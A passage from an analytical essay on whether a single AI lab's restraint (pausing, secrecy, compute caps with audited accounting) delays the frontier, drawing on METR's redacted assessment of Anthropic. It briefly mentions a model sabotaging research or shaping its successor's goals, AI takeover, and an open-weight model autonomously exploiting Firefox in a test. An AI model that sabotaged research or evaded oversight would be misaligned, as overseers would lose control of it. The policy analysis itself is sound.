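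A trailing lab can also affect the frontier by making the leader hurry. OpenAI's early launch of ChatGPT in 2022 suggests that fear of a rival's release can be enough.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model shows which trailing team matters most. In the model, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Suppose the first team is 0.1 ahead of the second and 0.3 ahead of the third, and enmity is 0.5.

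| Who drops out | Front-runner's lead | Front-runner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| third team | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| second team | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40% |
| first team | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |

The second team's withdrawal lowers the chance of disaster most, although it wouldn't delay the frontier if arrival dates are fixed. The third team's withdrawal does nothing, because the front-runner was only watching the second. Even a pause that put the second team another 0.1 behind would lower the chance of disaster to 60 percent.

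This is the best argument that a trailing lab's restraint matters, but it holds only if the leader uses the extra room for safety. The leader might instead keep its speed and extend its lead, especially if it is also racing to earn revenue or to stay ahead of China.

The leader also gains less time from one rival's pause when other rivals are close behind. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were tied on Epoch's index, with Google three points behind. If OpenAI had stopped then, Anthropic would have gained a lead of about six weeks. That is enough for some extra testing, but Anthropic would still have faced competition from Google.

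If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, the leader also puts pressure on the labs behind it. A leader's restraint would then delay its own progress and make it less frightening to those labs, reducing the pressure on them to race. Nobody has measured the pressure in either direction.

### The danger from a careless follower

The measure so far has been the date when someone first reaches a capability. For some dangers, the date when a capability becomes available without safeguards matters more, and a company in fifth place may be the first to make it available that way.

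Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index in October, 11 points behind the best closed models and 5 behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced half a year earlier. Yet Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Without human help, it studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet installed, worked out which flaws they repaired, and built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer. The researchers ran the test offline, and the same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser.

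Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger hacking models at the time, but they could watch for misuse and cut off customers, which Z.ai can't do once people have downloaded GLM-5.3. Attackers targeting Firefox would still have had GLM-5.3 if Anthropic had held back in October, but if Z.ai had kept its model private, those attackers would have had to wait for the next open-weight model of that strength or get past another company's safeguards.

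This argument applies best to misuse. If the main worry is that a very capable AI escapes human control, the most capable models matter most, and a lab that is seven months behind has that long to learn from what happens to the leader, though it might not do so.

### Passing the lead to someone less careful

A careful leader that waits too long lets a less careful lab arrive first. The model with three equal labs gives a rough idea of how much this raises the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful lab arrives first and 20 percent if either of the others does.

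| Who pauses for six months | Chance that the careful lab is first | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 33% | 16.7% |
| the careful lab | 24% | 17.6% |
| one careless lab | 38% | 16.2% |

Each pause also delays the first arrival by 1.7 months, which isn't included in the table. The careful lab's pause is worthwhile only if everyone uses that time well enough to lower the risk by at least one percentage point, whereas the careless lab's pause lowers the risk even if nobody uses the time. When labs are about level, which one is careless therefore matters more than which one is slightly ahead, but a careless lab is also the least likely to volunteer to pause.

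The commenter on StanislavKrym's post concludes that a careful lab should go neither too fast nor slower than everyone else. Under that advice, a lab with a clear lead can wait until the lead is nearly gone. The advice is harder to follow when the lead is uncertain, because the lab has to know when its rival will catch up to stop waiting just before then. The safest plan is to wait for less than the estimated lead, which leaves little time to wait if the estimate is two and a half months with a large error.

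Losing the lead would also weaken Amodei's "race to the top", though not end it. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. If they are right, another American company is most likely to benefit from a single lab's delay, and the question is how much less careful that company would be.

How much a careful lab loses also depends on whether it can regain the lead. The three-lab model has only one finish line, but real labs reach one capability after another. GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch's index in September, and Fable 5.2 replaced it in November. A lab that gives up first place for a few weeks can hope to win it back with its next model. Recursive self-improvement could end that pattern, because a lab with a better model would improve it faster, and small leads would grow into large ones. Amodei wrote in September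 that this process was starting across the industry. If leads start to grow this way, a careful lab would risk the most by waiting at about the time when a delay would be most valuable.

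## Which kinds of restraint are hardest to replace

A lab that decides to hold back also has to choose what to withhold. Some choices lose it customers without delaying the frontier, while others could use up its whole lead. The effect depends partly on whether a rival already has what the lab is withholding and, if not, how long the rival would need to build it. It also depends on whether the staff, chips and customers that the lab frees go to rivals, and whether the lab's other work makes up for the loss.

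The table orders the cases by how hard the restraint seems to replace, from easiest to hardest. Holding back a model that already exists does not count as delaying the frontier, even if the public has to wait for it.

| Kind of restraint | Case | Step delay | Estimated frontier delay | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a contract | Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | no end date | none | strong: court record and dated contracts |
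| Delaying a product | first Claude, 2022 | about 6 months | less than 2.5 months, and only through later investment | weak: company dates and guesses about demand |
| Delaying a product | Google's LaMDA, 2021–2023 | 22 months | none known | weak |
| Taking a product off sale | Fable 5, 2026, on government orders | 19 days | none known | moderate |
| Withholding a model that rivals can nearly match | GPT-2, 2019 | 264 days | none | strong: public replication |
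| Withholding a model that rivals can nearly match | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | 6 months | none | fairly strong: independent tests |
| Pausing part of training | OpenAI and Anthropic, summer 2026 | 2 weeks and several weeks | up to 2 weeks for OpenAI, unknown for Anthropic | weak: company accounts |
| Delaying one training run | Anthropic, from November 2026 | 6 weeks | 0 to 3 days | weak: one forecasting model |
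| Limiting new models in AI research | Anthropic's trial waiting period | 14 days per model | 0 to 4 weeks over the whole takeoff | weak: one forecasting model and a new promise |
| Keeping methods secret | advances behind Mythos Preview | 8 months so far | none while Anthropic leads | very weak |
| Moving chips and researchers to other work | proposed 15 percent cap, one leading lab alone | as long as the cap lasts | about 1 to 2.5 months | very weak: a rough industry estimate, scaled down |

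The evidence is strong only for restraint that doesn't delay the frontier at all. Outsiders can date contracts and releases, but restraint delays the frontier only by slowing a lab's research, which they can't see.

### Contracts, products and finished models

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms does badly on all four questions. Rivals already had suitable models, OpenAI signed within hours, the customer left, and Anthropic's research went on as before. A refusal can even help research slightly, because the lab can give its researchers the chips that would have served the customer.

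Delaying a product can have the same side effect on a larger scale. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a lab that uses 19 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 64 percent for research and development to make its models more capable. If the lab stopped serving customers and gave those chips to its researchers, they would have about 30 percent more computing power. No lab could afford this for long, since customers help pay for the chips. But a lab that postpones one launch during a chip shortage could move chips from serving customers to research for a few months, and its restraint would then bring the frontier forward. The effect of a delayed release therefore depends partly on how the lab uses its chips in the meantime.

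When labs are close, a withheld model is only a little harder to replace than a contract or product, even though a rival has to train a similar model before it can offer one. Other developers probably matched Mythos Preview within four to six months, whereas the Pentagon, admittedly in no hurry, took more than seven months to stop using Claude. Moving a customer's systems can evidently take longer than building a comparable model. Contracts, products and nearly matched models could therefore rank in almost any order of difficulty to replace.

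### Training runs and waiting periods

A lab that postpones a training run mostly replaces it by itself, because its research continues. In the forecast for Anthropic's postponed run, continued research makes up for about 39 of the 42 days. The run would otherwise be hard to replace, because no rival has the missing model and a rival might need months to build one.

The summer's pauses stopped reinforcement learning, which a lab can otherwise use to keep improving its current models while it waits for a new one. Each day of these pauses may therefore have delayed the two companies more than a day of a pause that let reinforcement learning continue. Neither company published enough detail about what it stopped for anyone to test this.

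A waiting period is harder for a lab to work around because it holds back the tools that the rest of the research depends on. It also gives rivals nothing, because the researchers keep their jobs, the chips stay in use and customers may not notice the wait.

Another reason for such limits besides the delay, according to Lifland and colleagues, is that they postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Competitors can only partly undo this benefit. If Anthropic keeps an untrustworthy model away from work on the next Claude, the next Claude is safer whatever OpenAI does, but that precaution doesn't help if the dangerous model is OpenAI's.

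### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Keeping research methods secret slows a lab's rivals rather than the lab itself. The best recent evidence on how much labs value this secrecy comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team test scores for unreleased models, figures on staffing and computing power, and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

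Most of METR's evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But according to their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

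The remaining public evidence would also fit a much smaller speed-up. METR's main analysis used Anthropic's version of Epoch's index and found that progress has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how hard the tests were gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models.

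That lower figure may mean Anthropic has sped up more than its competitors. If so, its lead is growing and the company is becoming harder to replace. But Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, so part of the apparent speed-up could be a return to its usual pace.

METR also estimated that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up by October 2026. It called the estimate subjective, and its main reasons are redacted.

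Anthropic had two motives for keeping the evidence secret. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said the details could show other labs how to go faster and were commercially sensitive. A company that cared only about profit would have redacted the same pages, so we can infer from the redactions that Anthropic thinks its methods are valuable, but not that it is trying to slow the field.

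### Who is delayed by a secret

Secrecy lengthens a leader's lead but doesn't delay the frontier, and the same is true of Fable 5's limits on AI research. So although secrecy is one of the hardest kinds of restraint for rivals to make up for, it is one of the least effective ways for a leader to delay the frontier.

A trailing lab can directly delay the frontier by keeping a better method secret, because the leader could use that method to advance faster if it were published. If Google had kept the transformer private, OpenAI would have had to find something similar itself before building GPT-2, or do without. The leader's choice matters more than a trailing lab's for most kinds of restraint, but secrecy can reverse this.

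### Rediscovery

Other labs are looking for the same improvements, so a secret lasts only until one of them finds it. Suppose three rivals search independently, each with a constant chance of success and an average search time of 12 months. On average, the quickest finds the method after 4 months, the next after 10 and the last after 22. Secrecy therefore delays the quickest rival, which is the one most likely to take the lead, less than a fifth as long as the slowest.

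Rivals can also catch up by using a different method. Anthropic never published the advances behind Mythos Preview, yet OpenAI probably reached the same level in cybersecurity within about four months. OpenAI may have rediscovered some of those advances, found others that worked equally well, or used more computing power.

Computing power can also make up for a missing method. If a secret technique doubles what a lab gets from each chip during training, a rival can match it by training on twice as many chips. One of the forecasts discussed earlier assumes that a lab's computing power grows 180 percent a year, which means it doubles in about eight months. Even a rival that never found the technique would be only about eight months late, and probably less, since it would make other improvements in the meantime.

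A lab loses a secret fastest when someone who knows it changes jobs, as two Google researchers did when they left to build Character.AI. A lab can also reveal something useful without describing any method. Once METR reported that AI was probably doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress, and said it saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, every competitor had a better reason to invest in automating research.

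### What outsiders lose

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous a lab's work has become. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

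The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it said those models might already have crossed the threshold, a possibility that readers of the public report were unlikely to notice.

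On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, but conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing the material but saying Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

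Byrne is right that a lab can keep a secret from competitors while still showing it to some outsiders. METR's work shows this, since its team saw the evidence and the public did not. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but a few legislators or officials add much less risk than is already posed by the many employees who know the methods and could leave for a rival.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the company would otherwise have allowed no report. He particularly regrets losing METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which anyone would need to predict how long the acceleration will last or how much a slowdown would achieve.

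Lifland and colleagues suggest using publication as a restraint. They would require labs to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25 percent, on safety research and to publish nearly all the code and results. A lab that used this share to develop a valuable new training method would have to give the method to its rivals, so it would have a strong reason to do that work with the rest of its computing power, within whatever limit applied there. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide whether each project was really about safety.

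### Chips that stay and chips that leave

Moving computing power out of research is at the top of the ranking mainly because it attacks the research that makes up for other kinds of restraint. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers and the computing power for their experiments matter equally:

research speed = √(researchers' output × computing power for experiments)

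"Research speed" here means how fast a lab's researchers, helped by AI tools, find better methods. Moving half the researchers to other work slows research to 71 percent of its former speed, and so does moving half the computing power used for experiments. Doing both slows it to 50 percent. Moving a tenth of the researchers and no computing power slows it only to 95 percent.

Cotra uses the same relationship to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's staff. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so for AI to double overall progress by improving methods alone, the lab has to find better methods two to three times as fast. Squaring that gives a four- to ninefold increase in researchers' output. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated about twelvefold,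 though METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. In this model, even a twelvefold gain in output makes research only about 3.5 times as fast unless the lab also has more chips for experiments.

The delay depends as much on what happens to the chips afterwards as on how many the lab takes off research. A lab that keeps its chips and uses them for customers or safety work denies them to its competitors. If it cancels an order, the manufacturer can sell the chips to the next company in the queue, and if it ends a lease, the cloud company can rent them to someone else.

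The two labs from the first example show how much it can matter whether the lab that pauses keeps its chips. Lab A is due to reach a capability in month 12 and lab B in month 15. A stops research at the start and doesn't resume before B arrives. If A keeps using its chips to serve customers, B arrives on schedule and the pause delays the frontier by three months. If A instead gives up its chips and B buys enough of them to have 50 percent more computing power for experiments from the start, B's research runs 22 percent faster. B then arrives after about 12.2 months, so the pause delays the frontier by about a week.

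These numbers are invented, and B would need time, electricity and buildings before it could use the chips. A's cancelled order would make little difference if B could already buy as many chips as it wanted.

A lab can't hold on to people in quite the same way. Researchers it reassigns to safety stay on its payroll and under its confidentiality rules, whereas those it dismisses can take their experience to a rival the next month. But reassigned researchers can also resign. If 20 of the more than 100 people Anthropic is reassigning went to OpenAI, OpenAI would gain their experience and whatever they remembered of Anthropic's methods. A lab therefore has to make the new work attractive, through pay, interesting problems or a promise that the move is temporary.

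Researchers may also come to matter less than computing power. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that computing power can increasingly supply research labor, because a company with more chips can run more AI workers as well as more experiments. Parrack applies this to countries and thinks the United States has enough of an advantage over China in chips to slow down. For a single lab, the argument implies that moving staff off research without also moving their chips will slow research less and less, because the remaining staff can use those chips to run AI agents in their colleagues' place.

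### A 15 percent cap on capabilities work

Larsen and Dean, who work with the AI Futures Project, propose applying this idea to the whole industry. They would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable, including experiments, training runs, data preparation and the AI agents that help with this work. In their example, capabilities work takes 66 percent of a lab's computing power at first, counting the power used for customer conversations that the lab later trains on.

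| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that catch misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 percent starting in January 2027, slightly stricter than this example, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that their abilities far exceed those of any earlier system. Larsen and Dean don't think a year is likely to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting. They say they published the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

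Cotra's formula gives a crude check on the one-year delay. A cut from 66 to 15 percent leaves capabilities work with 23 percent of its former computing power. If the researchers' output doesn't change, research runs at 48 percent of its old speed. If nearly all of that output comes from AI agents, which need chips too, the speed could fall as low as 23 percent. The AI Futures Project's median forecast for AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work is July 2027, about six months after the cap would begin. At the reduced speeds, six months of research would take 13 to 26 months, a delay of roughly 7 to 20 months. One year is within that range, but the delay depends heavily on whether people or agents are doing the research.

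### One lab under the cap

The estimate of a year assumes that the whole industry slows down. If one lab adopted the cap alone, it might still be delayed by about a year, but its rivals would continue at full speed. It could therefore delay the frontier by at most its lead (about two and a half months for Anthropic in early November). If the lab had only an even chance of being first, the expected delay to the frontier would be closer to one month.

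That is still far more than the two or three days Anthropic can expect from its postponed training run. It also means that a lab acting alone has no reason to keep the cap for a full year. After five months of research at half speed, it would have lost its entire lead of two and a half months. Another lab would then be in front, and continuing would put the first lab further behind without adding to the delay. If the first lab has kept its chips, it can return them to research much faster than it could order new ones.

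Its competitors would notice the change first in the market. A lab that more than doubled the service it sold would probably have to lower its prices, and it would take some customers from rivals. The rivals would then have less revenue to spend on new chips, but in the short run they could do research on the chips that had served those customers. Nobody has estimated which effect would be larger.

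### Taking computing power from customers instead

A lab can free up chips for safety research by serving fewer customers or by doing less capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two options in an economic model of a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking chips from customers doesn't change when any capability arrives, while taking them from capability research delays capabilities and gives safety researchers more time before each one.

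In Gan's simulations, moving chips from serving customers to safety work early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent under a more optimistic starting assumption. Also slowing capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point, even under the best rule Gan tested. If this is right, a lab could substantially reduce the risk without slowing its capability research, and its rivals' speed would matter less.

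The result depends on a lab being able to speed up safety research by adding chips, whereas Lifland expects the research to take many years even with AI systems helping. Gan's lab also has no competitors, so the customers it turns away have nowhere else to go. In reality, many would buy from a rival and help pay for its next model. The rival's models would be no safer unless it adopted the results of the safety research, which is a good reason to publish them.

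### Checking where the chips went

A promise to move chips to safety work is easy to break, because the same chips can switch between safety and capability experiments within a day. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and publish the totals after an outside auditor has checked them. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research, including waiting periods, needs this kind of accounting. Otherwise a lab could obey the rule on the chips that auditors watch and break it on the rest.

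In the longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic scheme wouldn't stop a company determined to cheat. A company could do research on chips that aren't in its records or mislabel capability work, and either could happen without any intent to deceive. Dean and Larsen think stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing power, a lab that reported using 15 percent, the most the cap allows, might actually be using 21 percent, which is two fifths more.

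An honest lab could start publishing such accounts before anyone required it to. Larsen and Dean hope competitors would then believe a company that says it is slowing down, and be more willing to slow down too. A less cooperative rival would also learn from these accounts exactly when the leader had become easier to overtake.
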